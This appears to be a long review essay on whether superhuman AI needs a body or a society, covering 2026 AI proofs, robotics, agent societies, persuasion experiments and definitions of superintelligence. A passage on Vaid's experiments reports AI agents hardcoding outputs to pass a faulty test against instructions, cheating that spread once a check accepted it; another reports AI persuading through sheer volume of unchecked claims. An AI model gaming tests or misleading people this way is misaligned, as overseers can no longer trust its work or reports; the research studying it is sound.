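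Bakshi treats agreement between independent disciplines as evidence that a requirement holds for every general intelligence. But anthropology, law and economics all study human beings, so they could agree because people need something that machines don't. Bakshi recognises that people are the only known example of general intelligence, and relies on the test of necessity to separate what any intelligence needs from what people happen to have. Applying that test to grounding requires knowing what an ungrounded system cannot do, which is the point in dispute.

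The paper's main conclusion is that no single advance in AI design can produce AGI. Bakshi bases this on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's idea that one science often cannot define its concepts in the terms of another. Physics has no definition of money, for example, because money can be coins, paper or entries in a computer. Bakshi argues that the 23 requirements similarly belong to different levels of description, and that progress on one level is not progress on another. Even if so, progress on one level can still cause progress on another. Nobody can define the price of bread in chemical terms, but a cheaper fertiliser can lower it. A better learning method might likewise improve a machine's common sense, bargaining and legal reasoning together. Bakshi makes five predictions and states what result would refute each, so future tests could settle the question.

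### Mathematics and physics in 2026

In late October 2026, OpenAI announced a group of results from one of its internal models. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) lists among them a proof of the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension. The conjecture is about how sharply waves can focus. It implies the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how small a region can be if it has room for a needle pointing in every direction. People can try this with a real needle only in two or three dimensions.

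Another result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists have used for decades to describe the particles that carry forces. Nobody had proved that its quantum version is mathematically well defined in four dimensions (three of space and one of time) until OpenAI's model did. The proof settles half of a prize problem. The other half, about the mass of the theory's particles, is still open.

Five physicists and mathematicians reviewed the Yang–Mills proof. A computer could check the reasoning, but people had to judge whether the theorem was the one OpenAI had announced. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, report that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that it did not properly credit the earlier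 work it rests on. Collins had warned that people often help a machine and then give it all the credit. Here the experts helped by specifying more exactly what had to be proved, but they did not have to repair the proof.

The best-known result came in November and concerned the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on one line, apart from a trivial set (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). This limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the usual estimate is 78,628. The hypothesis implies that this estimate is off by less than 550.

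In August, Anthropic had reported that an unreleased version of its model Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but that the attempt had raised the proportion of zeros that mathematicians could prove to be on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a full proof he had found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and would take more than six months to read at one line a second without sleep.

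The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library checked the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they confirmed that the library stated the hypothesis correctly, that the code ran without errors, and that it proved exactly that statement. Several independent programs then checked the reasoning. Two of them come with proofs that they cannot accept an invalid proof.

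Alpöge set much of the direction. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account, in which he chose two ideas to combine and found the right setting for them, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". An older proof of a related result had used multiplicity, the number of times a zero is repeated, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Claude suggested imitating multiplicity with a chain of operations called theta lifts, using √X of them for a sum that runs up to X, or a thousand for a sum up to a million.

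A person with a body therefore helped to find this proof, so it is weaker evidence of what a machine can do alone. OpenAI's October release is better evidence. It contained 377 results, most of them from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine comparison summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

Late in November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that there is no fast way to calculate the permanent of a large table of numbers, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. If the rows of a small table are a, b and c, d, its determinant is ad − bc and its permanent is ad + bc. Mathematicians have long known a fast way to find the determinant of a very large table. The proofs confirm a 1979 conjecture that no comparable method exists for the permanent.

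In 2012 Heylighen predicted that a machine cut off from the world could do little beyond puzzles, games and data mining. Counting a mathematical proof as a puzzle would defend his prediction, but "puzzles" would then include much of mathematics and theoretical physics, where the best human work certainly counts as scientific creativity, one of the fields in Bostrom's 1998 definition. The prediction would then hardly limit what a machine without a body can do.

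These systems were also less isolated than a brain in a vat. The proof checker Lean rejects any step that does not follow, so a model that writes proofs in it can try a step, get an error and try again, much like Heylighen's walker on the ice. A program can get this kind of feedback without a body, as Etzioni argued against Brooks in 1993.

Part of Heylighen's argument still holds. A proof that a physical theory is consistent doesn't show that nature obeys it, and physicists needed particle accelerators to find out whether it does. All the problems in this record were also well defined before the work began, or became so when experts made them more exact. The results refute the claim that advanced reasoning requires a body, but they provide much less evidence about Jaeger's large world, where somebody first has to find out what the problem is.

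### Concepts from people who have bodies

A critic can reply that these systems still depended on bodies, because they learned from text and nearly all of it came from people who had grown up seeing, grasping and walking. Bakshi cites the view of George Lakoff and Mark Johnson that people build abstract concepts out of bodily experience, as when they say that prices "rise" or that an argument is "full of holes". Mathematicians speak of lines, spheres and neighbourhoods, so a machine that learns their language learns ideas that originated in bodily experience.

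This is a good reason to think that today's AI depends causally on human bodies, but it doesn't show that the AI needs a body of its own. A woman who has been blind from birth can rely on other people's sight to learn that scarlet is closer to orange than to blue. Learning from people also doesn't limit AI to what people already know. Claude suggested a chain of theta lifts that no mathematician had written down, even if its ingredients came from human mathematics.

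The critic could strengthen the reply by saying that a model's words have meaning only because people with bodies read them. The Yang–Mills review lends this some support, since physicists had to judge what the formal theorem was about. But this is a claim about where meaning comes from. Even if it is true, a machine could still find proofs that no person had found, and people could use them.

In *Artificial Bodies and the Promise of Abstraction* (2021), the philosopher Peter Wolfendale separates what enables thinking from what limits it. He uses this distinction to explain why it is easy to conclude that every thinker depends on a body because humans do. People use the distance between their ears to locate a noise, but it doesn't follow that every thinker needs ears, or that people can think only about what their senses can reach.

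Wolfendale's main example is a theorem of Stephen Smale's, which implies that a sphere can be turned inside out without creasing it. The surface has to pass through itself, so nobody can do this with a real ball, and when Smale proved the theorem nobody could picture the process. Several mathematicians eventually worked out a way together, including Bernard Morin, who was blind. They experienced shapes differently but were thinking about the same sphere. Wolfendale calls this the promise of abstraction, and he sees no reason why machines or aliens could not join in.

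Morin still had hands and could explore a model by touch, so his case shows only that mathematicians can do without sight. The proofs of 2026 extend Wolfendale's point to systems with no ordinary senses. They also fit his guess that engineers would need to combine two kinds of program to make progress. He thought that programs built on explicit rules were well organised but too slow for a complicated world, while neural networks were fast but poor at combining what they had learned. A language model that proposes steps for Lean to check is roughly such a combination.

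Wolfendale also divides embodiment into three parts. A mind has to run on something physical, which he calls incarnation, and it has to affect an environment and be affected by it, which he calls interaction. The third part, immersion, is a practical feel for one's surroundings, such as a driver's sense of how wide the car is. In people the three go together, but he argues that they could be separated, as they would be if a brain in one place controlled an android in another. A language model connected to Lean has incarnation and a narrow form of interaction. Whether it also needs immersion probably depends on the work, and the need seems greatest for physical work.

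### Robots in unfamiliar places

Robots have made much less progress than programs that write proofs. At the end of 2025, the winning entry in the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition in household chores, scored 26 per cent. The competition used a realistic simulation, gave partial credit for unfinished chores, and supplied 200 human demonstrations of each of its 50 tasks. An unfamiliar chore in a real house would presumably be harder.

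Other work from 2025 suggests that robots can learn to handle unfamiliar surroundings. The company Physical Intelligence had a robot tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes where it had never been. After training in about a hundred different places, its model did nearly as well in a new place as a model that had trained there. Both results are a year old, and robots may well have improved since.

Kuehn, La Delfa and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Co-exist, So Must Embodied Artificial Agents*, say that robots do remarkably well in controlled settings but still struggle outside them. They blame the way robots are trained. A robot usually gets most of its abilities before deployment, from data collected elsewhere, so it has general habits but little knowledge of the place where it ends up. This is less of a problem in a factory, which can arrange its workbenches to suit the robot, than in homes,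 which are all arranged differently.

Their example of local knowledge comes from a hospital. Researchers found that the handwriting, wear and marks on the paper record cards on patients' beds influenced doctors' decisions, as well as the words. A robot that had learned only what is usually written on record cards would miss these cues, and the ward's habits would keep changing after its training ended.

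Kuehn and colleagues propose a standard that a success rate does not capture. Let Q(t) be how well things are going in a household at time t. A robot "co-exists" with the person who lives there if it keeps adapting to that person, and the person to it, and if from some time T onwards

Q(t, with the robot) ≥ Q(t, without the robot)

as judged from the point of view of each. A robot could wash every dish and still fail, because it kept getting in the cook's way. The researchers also worry about what happens when a robot cannot adapt, because the people then have to. If families rearrange their kitchens to suit a robot, its success rate will go up without any gain in its ability.

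Machines were proving new theorems before they could reliably clean a kitchen. This supports Brooks's view that sensing and moving are the hard part, at least for engineers, but counts against his view that reasoning has to be built on top of them.

If physical work counts towards superintelligence, a robot body would help only if the system could control it well. A machine could in principle meet this practical requirement without being alive.

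### Why a robot may not be embodied

Some researchers who take embodiment seriously think that giving AI a robot body makes no fundamental difference. In *Glamour muscles*, Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023) argue that choosing a movement is not fundamentally different from choosing a word. In both cases, a machine turns inputs into outputs, and its designers define both. A robot may learn more efficiently because it can collect its own data by moving around, but a program with enough of the right data could learn the same things. They call such robots "glamour muscles" because the robots copy the look of a living body without doing the work of building and maintaining one.

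Beaulieu and Kriegman call a system embodied if it helps determine what its body is and has to keep that body from falling apart. A phone does not qualify. It can warn its owner that its battery is low, but if the owner ignores the warning, the phone will work just as well once it is charged the next day. An organism that runs out of energy dies, and its whole structure reflects the need to avoid that.

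An experiment by the cyberneticist Gordon Pask gives an idea of what they want. Pask grew metal threads in a chemical solution by passing electricity through it. He gave more current to the structures whose output responded somewhat to sound, and over time the threads developed into a crude vibration sensor that nobody had designed. By contrast, an image classifier will never begin to sense temperature unless somebody adds a thermometer, even if sensing temperature would help it classify images.

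On this account, a program that cannot move through space might be "more embodied than a walking, talking robot" if it could remake itself and had something to lose. Beaulieu and Kriegman think that neither language models nor household robots are embodied, so the models' successes and the robots' failures would not be evidence for or against embodiment. Chalmers's suggestion that engineers could simply build in a body would also be much harder to carry out, because a robot with good hands would not be enough.

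Their argument is partly about performance. They expect a machine that can change its own senses and abilities to be useful for problems where nobody knows in advance what to measure. This is plausible and close to what Jaeger says about large worlds. But human scientists have solved many such problems by building new instruments rather than growing new organs, and a machine might do the same. Pask's threads show that a system can acquire a sense nobody designed, but not that this is the only or best way to find out what matters.

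Beaulieu and Kriegman accept that a machine open to this much change always risks breaking down, but they see benefits for users, who could shape it without being experts. Bruiger considers a machine's ability to reproduce and physically modify itself a very tempting goal, but says people should avoid it "at all costs" because they could no longer control the result.

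## 2023 to 2026: whether superhuman intelligence must be social

The AI systems that proved theorems without a body had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so their success does not settle how far intelligence depends on a society. Between 2023 and 2026, some researchers concluded from this reliance on human writing that a large language model is a way for people to use what other people know, rather than a mind. Others concluded that AI will exceed people only as a society of many agents, which are programs that pursue a task over many steps and choose their own actions. The sociologist James Evans co-wrote papers supporting both views.

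### Models as libraries and markets

The psychologist Alison Gopnik calls language models cultural technologies because, like writing and printing, they change how knowledge passes from one person to another. *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), an early statement of this view, grants that models can imitate millions of writers but denies that they innovate. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) also compares them to markets and bureaucracies, which condense more information than anyone could handle into summaries people can use. When the price of flour rises, a baker uses less of it without needing to know whether a drought or a rail strike caused the increase. A model condenses text in a similar way, so someone who asks it for a job application letter is drawing on the letters of thousands of earlier applicants.

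On this view, asking how intelligent a model is makes about as little sense as asking how intelligent a library is. Farrell and colleagues say that people and other animals perceive a changing world, revise their ideas about it and set themselves new goals. They argue that large models do not do this and that making them larger will not help, but they see no reason in principle why some other artificial system could not do it.

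The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2025) says in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* that language models have no beliefs, desires or goals and do not reason. He borrows the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which belongs to individuals and dies with them, and intellect, which they leave for others to use. The alphabet is an example of intellect, because millions of people use it who could never have invented it. Shalizi thinks models give people access to a vast store of intellect but have no intelligence of their own.

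The comparison explains well where a model's knowledge comes from, but not what the model can do with it. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) describes a move that AlphaGo discovered by playing against itself and later used in a match. AlphaGo estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human player would choose that move. Companies also train language models by rewarding correct answers, which takes them beyond reproducing the patterns in their text. A library cannot prove an open conjecture. Shalizi could reply that a model can produce a proof without believing it. If so, a machine without beliefs could still meet Bostrom's definition.

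Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, still call it a "category error" to regard large models as self-motivated agents in the making. This claim is about motives, so it could be true even of a system that was better than people in every field.

### The argument from history

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect AI to become far more capable than it is now. But they object to the forecast that it will do so as one gigantic mind improving itself, calling that forecast "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption".

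Evans and colleagues' main argument is that each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new kind of social unit, not from better individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language then let people build on what earlier generations had learned, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate work for longer than any of their members lived. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand how the accounts served the economy, but the accounting system worked anyway, and Evans and colleagues consider it more intelligent than the scribe.

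They expect AI to continue the sequence, since models learn from the record of that social life. An agent with a hard problem can already copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results. They predict that the next leap will come from billions of people interacting with even more agents, and that intelligence will grow as a city does. This resembles Heylighen's Global Brain, except that machines do more of the thinking.

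The primate example fits their argument poorly, because if life in larger groups favoured larger brains, that leap was an improvement to individual brains. Biologists also disagree about whether group size was the cause. Alex DeCasien and colleagues (2017) compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did.

Writing and bureaucracy fit the argument better, because human brains changed very little while these institutions spread. But the improvements may have had to be social because nobody could redesign the brain. AI developers can improve how models are organised and also replace the models with better ones within months. Human history therefore does not show which kind of improvement will matter more for machines.

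### Arguments inside one model

Evans and colleagues also rely on experiments with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this working resembles a conversation. Evans and Agüera y Arcas are among its authors.

The researchers gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and following instructions to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four models without that training. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then read the working and counted four behaviours:

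- asking a question and answering it
- moving to a different point of view
- setting two views against each other
- reconciling them

Its counts agreed fairly well with a human rater's. DeepSeek-R1's working was longer than that of DeepSeek-V3, a model built on the same base. After adjusting for length, DeepSeek-R1's working was about 35 percentage points more likely to contain a question and answer, and 21 points more likely to contain a change of view. On one chemistry problem, an objection that a molecule was not benzene interrupted DeepSeek-R1's working. DeepSeek-V3's working contained no challenges to its own steps, and its answer was wrong.

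A habit that accompanies good reasoning need not cause it, so the researchers intervened in a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They found a feature, or pattern of internal activity, that responds to words such as "Oh!" used to express surprise or realisation. About two thirds of the contexts in which it appeared were conversations. The researchers strengthened or weakened this feature while the model attempted 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, each of which involved combining several numbers to reach a target. For example, given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, it could answer (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

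| Surprise feature | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Weakened | 23.8% |
| Left alone | 27.1% |
| Strengthened | 54.8% |

Strengthening the feature made all four conversational behaviours more common, and the model also checked its results more often. Other conversational features, chosen at random, helped much less. They raised accuracy by about four points more than random features unrelated to conversation.

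The researchers also tested whether conversation would appear without encouragement. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on the same kind of puzzle, with 90 per cent of the reward for a correct answer and 10 per cent for the right format. Over 250 rounds, its accuracy rose from almost nothing to about 58 per cent. Questions and conflicts between views became more common, although neither earned a reward. By round 120, the model's written reasoning read like an exchange between two characters who called themselves "we", one of whom suggested trying negative numbers. The characters rarely reconciled their views and instead tried competing approaches.

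In a further comparison, some copies of the model were first trained on solutions written as dialogues, and others on solutions to the same problems written as monologues. After 40 rounds of reinforcement learning, the copies trained on dialogues solved 38 per cent of the puzzles and those trained on monologues solved 28 per cent. The gap was larger for a small Llama model, at 40 per cent against 18 after 150 rounds. But a Qwen model that was not first trained on either kind of solution eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogues.

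Evans and colleagues go too far when they conclude that conversational structure "causally accounts" for the advantage of reasoning models on hard problems. Their intervention changed one small model's performance on one kind of puzzle, and weakening the feature lowered its score by only about three points, so most of the model's existing ability did not depend on that feature. A surprised "Oh!" isn't necessarily social either, since a man adding up a bill by himself may say "wait" when the total looks wrong. The feature may help by prompting the model to look again, without involving even an imaginary second person.

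Qwen was trained on a great deal of human dialogue before the experiment began, so reinforcement learning could strengthen an existing habit of conversation rather than create one. The result is good evidence that arguing with itself helps a model solve these puzzles, and that a model will start doing so if it has already learned how.

### One system or many

Even if conversation explains the whole advantage, it took place inside single models, which suggests that engineers can build some of the benefits of a society into one system, much as Chalmers said they could. A single superhuman mind would then still be possible if it argued with itself. Kim and colleagues leave open whether the models' reasoning is a discussion in a simulated group or one mind's simulation of a discussion. *Superintelligence 5* says that human groups often do better than one person because their members think differently.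 A single fast system could also try different approaches, one after another.

DeepSeek-R1 is a single program whose working reads like several people, but the number of minds can also be unclear when a group of people carries out one program. In January 1956, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had designed a program to prove theorems in logic but had no computer to run it on. In Simon's account, which Shalizi quotes, they gave instruction cards to Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students. Each person acted as one part of the program or its memory, and together they proved the theorems.

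A real group still has an advantage over an imagined one. A barrister preparing for trial can think up objections to her own case, but not the witness her opponent has found. Other people have information she lacks, and they make different mistakes. The voices in one model all come from the same training, as do the copies an agent makes of itself. Evans and colleagues therefore have a stronger case for societies of agents that differ in training, or in what they can observe, than for societies of copies.

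### Persuading strangers

Machines would need social skills to form a society with people, and Bostrom's 1998 definition also requires those skills. Persuasion seems like the kind of task Collins expected machines outside society to fail at, because a good persuader has to sense what will annoy a stranger and when to stop pressing, and few people could put that knowledge into words.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, had prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The table gives the change in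 agreement relative to a control group who chatted about something unrelated.

| Persuader | Change towards the policy (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best tenth of entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters then spent eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them, including what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. Their results did not improve by a statistically significant amount. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity raised it by about 7 pence. Most of the effect on opinions had faded five to ten months later, when AI's effect was about two points and the human persuaders' effect was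 too small to detect.

The AI won mainly by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and started almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

The AI's tie with elite debaters still counts against Collins's prediction, at least for short written conversations between strangers. Collins would have placed the system outside society, but it had apparently learned enough from text about how people argue to match them without living among them. Its advantage beyond that came from facts and figures, which are the kind of knowledge a community can state explicitly.

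Collins had also said that machines seem capable partly because people overlook their mistakes, and the experiment partly supports this. The number of claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. Human persuaders benefited from this too. Comforting an old friend or settling a quarrel between neighbours depends on trust built over years, which a chat between strangers cannot test.

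### Collective stupidity

The network scientist Petter Holme admires Evans and his colleagues but finds their argument hollow. Holme (2026), in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, points out that groups can also make their members more foolish. He suggests that collective intelligence and collective stupidity might now cancel out, so that neither people nor societies of agents could get much further. He would rather researchers stopped arguing from human society, which AI may soon no longer resemble, and he distrusts forecasts of a breakthrough from people with a stake in it. (All three authors of the argument from history work with a research team at Google.)

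Holme presents the cancelling out only as a possibility that nobody has excluded. The proofs that AI produced later in 2026 count against a general standstill, at least in mathematics. But he is right that adding members need not make a group more intelligent. Suppose 101 agents each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time, but if 100 of them copy the first, it will be right only 60 per cent of the time. Their agreement will then make the answer look more reliable than it is.

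Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied harmful copying in 17 experiments. AI agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. For example, if a test for an addition program wrongly expected 2 + 2 to be 5, an agent could cheat by making the program return 5 for those two numbers. The instructions forbade such cheating and told agents to report any task they could not complete.

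Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. Others worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Among agents who saw that the check had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

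Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. The share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12 per cent when they posted warnings. In smaller teams, a warning worked much less well once the cheat had been accepted into the record.

A single sentence saying that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests also led 30 of 68 agents to cheat, though they had not seen anyone else do so. A teammate's code showed agents both how to cheat and that they could get away with it. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so they are better evidence of how cheating can spread than of how often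 it would start.

These results support Evans and colleagues' recommendation that developers put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves, because the experiments show how much a badly designed check can matter. The results weaken the researchers' claim that an agent's identity matters less than its ability to fill a role, just as a court can work whoever the judge is. Models behaved very differently under the same rules. With an accepted cheat in view, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, while several other models usually copied the cheat.

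### Whether a society of agents would count

A society of agents that avoided these faults might outperform people in nearly every field. Whether it would be a superintelligence depends on which of Bostrom's definitions one uses. In 1998 Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community, partly because they cannot hold a conversation as a person can. A society of agents could largely avoid that problem, because its members exchange messages quickly and one of them could speak for the rest. A person talking to it might not notice that it was more than one agent.

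Bostrom's other reason was that such groups are not intellects, but he does not explain what makes something an intellect. Having many parts cannot disqualify a system, since he accepts networked computers. If resembling a market or a bureaucracy disqualifies it, and Farrell and colleagues are right that large models resemble them, then even a single model that surpassed everyone at everything would not count as a superintelligence. That would be strange, because his definition is meant to leave open how a superintelligence works.

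Bostrom's 2014 account of collective superintelligence makes clear that a group can count as superintelligent, but it sets a higher standard. The new system must outperform existing groups as well as the best individual. A team of agents might understand biology better than any biologist and still discover less in a year than all the world's biologists do together. This standard fits the view of Evans and colleagues, who doubt that "human scale" has a clear meaning when human intelligence is already collective. The standard also rises over time, because scientists who work with AI are harder to outperform than scientists were in 2014.

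Evans and colleagues reject the idea of superintelligence as a solitary mind, but they still expect intelligence to become radically more powerful. They also deny that intelligence is a single quantity, though Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't require it to be one.

Even if superintelligence must be social, it could be purely artificial unless the society had to include people. Evans and colleagues want to include people so that people and agents can check one another, as the branches of a government do. This is a reason to keep people involved, but it doesn't show that the system would think less well without them. None of the voices in Kim and colleagues' experiments belonged to a person. If people remain part of the society, the superintelligence might be humanity together with its machines, which no company could build by itself.

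## 2023 to 2026: the declared aim of firms and governments, and how it could be measured

Several companies nevertheless say they intend to build a superintelligence, and since September 2026 the US government has used the word for all AI. Whether a company could tell that it had succeeded depends on what it means by the word. The companies' published descriptions vary so widely that one system could easily meet some and fall far short of others.

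### Seven wordings

The most detailed definition comes from Google DeepMind's *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which grades AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" system reaches the 90th percentile and an "exceptional" one the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everybody. Systems are compared only with people who have the relevant skill, so a program that writes English is measured against fluent, literate adults. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, counts as superhuman at one task. The paper defines an artificial superintelligence as a system that is superhuman across a wide range of non-physical tasks.

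A program slightly better than the world's best translator would outperform everybody and so count as superhuman at translation, whereas Bostrom's definition requires a large lead. The scale has no higher level, so it cannot distinguish a system just ahead of everyone from one far ahead.

Morris and colleagues count social abilities, such as working out what another person is thinking, and stress learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. They do not require physical ability, though they say it would make a system more general. They give thin reasons for leaving it out, namely that most other definitions do so and that AI's physical skills lag behind the rest. They allow that a system might need a body to learn enough about the world for some cognitive tasks, in which case a body would be a cause of superintelligence but not part of its definition.

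"Levels of AGI" (2023) does not propose a test. It calls for one that includes open-ended tasks and that testers keep extending with new ones. It leaves open what share of the tasks a system must pass, but suggests the share will be very high and probably not 100 per cent, because people are generally intelligent and still fail at some tasks.

OpenAI's leaders gave a looser account in a May 2023 post, *Governance of superintelligence*. They described superintelligence as AI dramatically more capable than AGI, and thought that within ten years AI might exceed experts in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. Accountants can at least estimate what a corporation produces. The comparison is also with an organised group, which is much harder to outdo than one expert. By July 2024, according to Fortune (2024), OpenAI had spoken of a system more intelligent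 than all humans put together. It is hard to see how anyone would test this far higher standard, because there is no measurement of humanity's combined intelligence to compare a system with.

Safe Superintelligence, a company that OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, announced that it had one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence, but did not define the term. Mark Zuckerberg's *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025) did not define it either. It set out Meta's plan to give everyone a superintelligence that helps them pursue their own aims, such as creating things or being a better friend. The plan specifies whose goals the system should serve, but this kind of help doesn't show that a system is superintelligent, since a diary with birthdays marked in it can also help someone be a better friend.

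Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, proposed a "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025. He wants systems that stay under human control and mostly focus on particular problems. His main example is a medical superintelligence with expert-level skill across the whole range of diagnosis. No single doctor covers that range, so the system would exceed every doctor in breadth even if it only equalled the specialists in each field. Bostrom would call this a domain-specific superintelligence, which a company could build without building a superintelligence in his usual sense.

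Microsoft's evidence shows how much the choice of human comparison group matters. In June 2025 the company reported that its diagnostic system had solved up to 85.5 per cent of 304 difficult published cases, while experienced doctors solved about 20 per cent of those they tried. The doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or search engines, and so without the social support they normally have. A hospital department would probably have done better. Morris and colleagues leave open whether people should have their usual tools in such comparisons, but lean towards allowing tools that people would use in practice, as drivers now use electronic safety aids.

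The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Its introduction gives the clearest short definition of superintelligence, as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to Bostrom's definition, though "all humans" could mean each person separately or everybody working together.

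President Trump's order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), uses the term by far the most broadly. It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the order changes the name but not the legal scope. That scope includes any machine-based system, such as a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives people have set.

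Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the order's justification that today's systems "far exceed what was envisioned" when people first spoke of artificial intelligence. This may well be true, but it compares AI with old expectations of AI, not with people. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to draft a new legal definition.

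| Wording | What a system must exceed | By how much | In which tasks | Physical tasks | Social tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2023 | Every skilled person | Any margin | A wide range | Not required | Included |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Experts, and AGI | "Dramatically" beyond AGI | Most domains, with a large corporation's output | Not stated | Not stated |
| Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
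| Meta, 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Whatever helps its user | Not stated | Friendship is an example |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Any one expert's range | Not stated | Possibly one field, such as medicine | Not stated | Not stated |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | All humans | Significantly | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Apparently not | Not stated |
| US executive order, 2026 | Nothing | No margin | Any prediction, recommendation or decision | Not required | Not required |

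None of the aims in the table requires a body, and only DeepMind's wording plainly requires social ability. Critics who think intelligence depends on both are right that the official aims mostly leave them out. The firms could reply that their aims rule out neither, and that OpenAI's comparison with a corporation would be hard to meet without much cooperation.

A company can work towards a vaguely defined goal for years, but vague wording does more harm in a ban, because a court has to decide whether the defendant built what the law forbids. Giella reports that Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress in early December 2026 to ban superintelligence. If Congress used the word as the executive order does, the ban would cover spam filters. Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to reserve the word for large language models that are close to the "high bar" of superintelligence or have reached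 it, but he does not say how high that bar is.

Some executives talk as if the goal were almost reached. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported in August 2026 that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both said the world was "in the singularity", the period in which machines speed up their own development. Axios describes a more testable milestone that the industry had not reached, in which AI repeatedly helps to build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance. An observer could check this by counting the tasks people still do in building them. Reaching the milestone would show that AI was very good at AI research, the ability Good's intelligence explosion requires, but not that the same AI was better than people at teaching children or running a court.

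### A thousand times smarter

Giella also quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who has warned of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Intelligence tests do not provide a scale for measuring how many times smarter one thing is than another.

A five-tonne elephant is a thousand times as heavy as a five-kilogram cat because weight has a true zero and equal units, but IQ has neither. Psychologists set the average at 100 and spread the scores so that about two thirds of people fall between 85 and 115. An IQ therefore measures how rare a performance is among people. If the same pattern held at the extremes, the highest scorer among eight billion people would get about 195. An IQ of 100,000 would be meaningless, so it could not describe a mind a thousand times as clever as the average.

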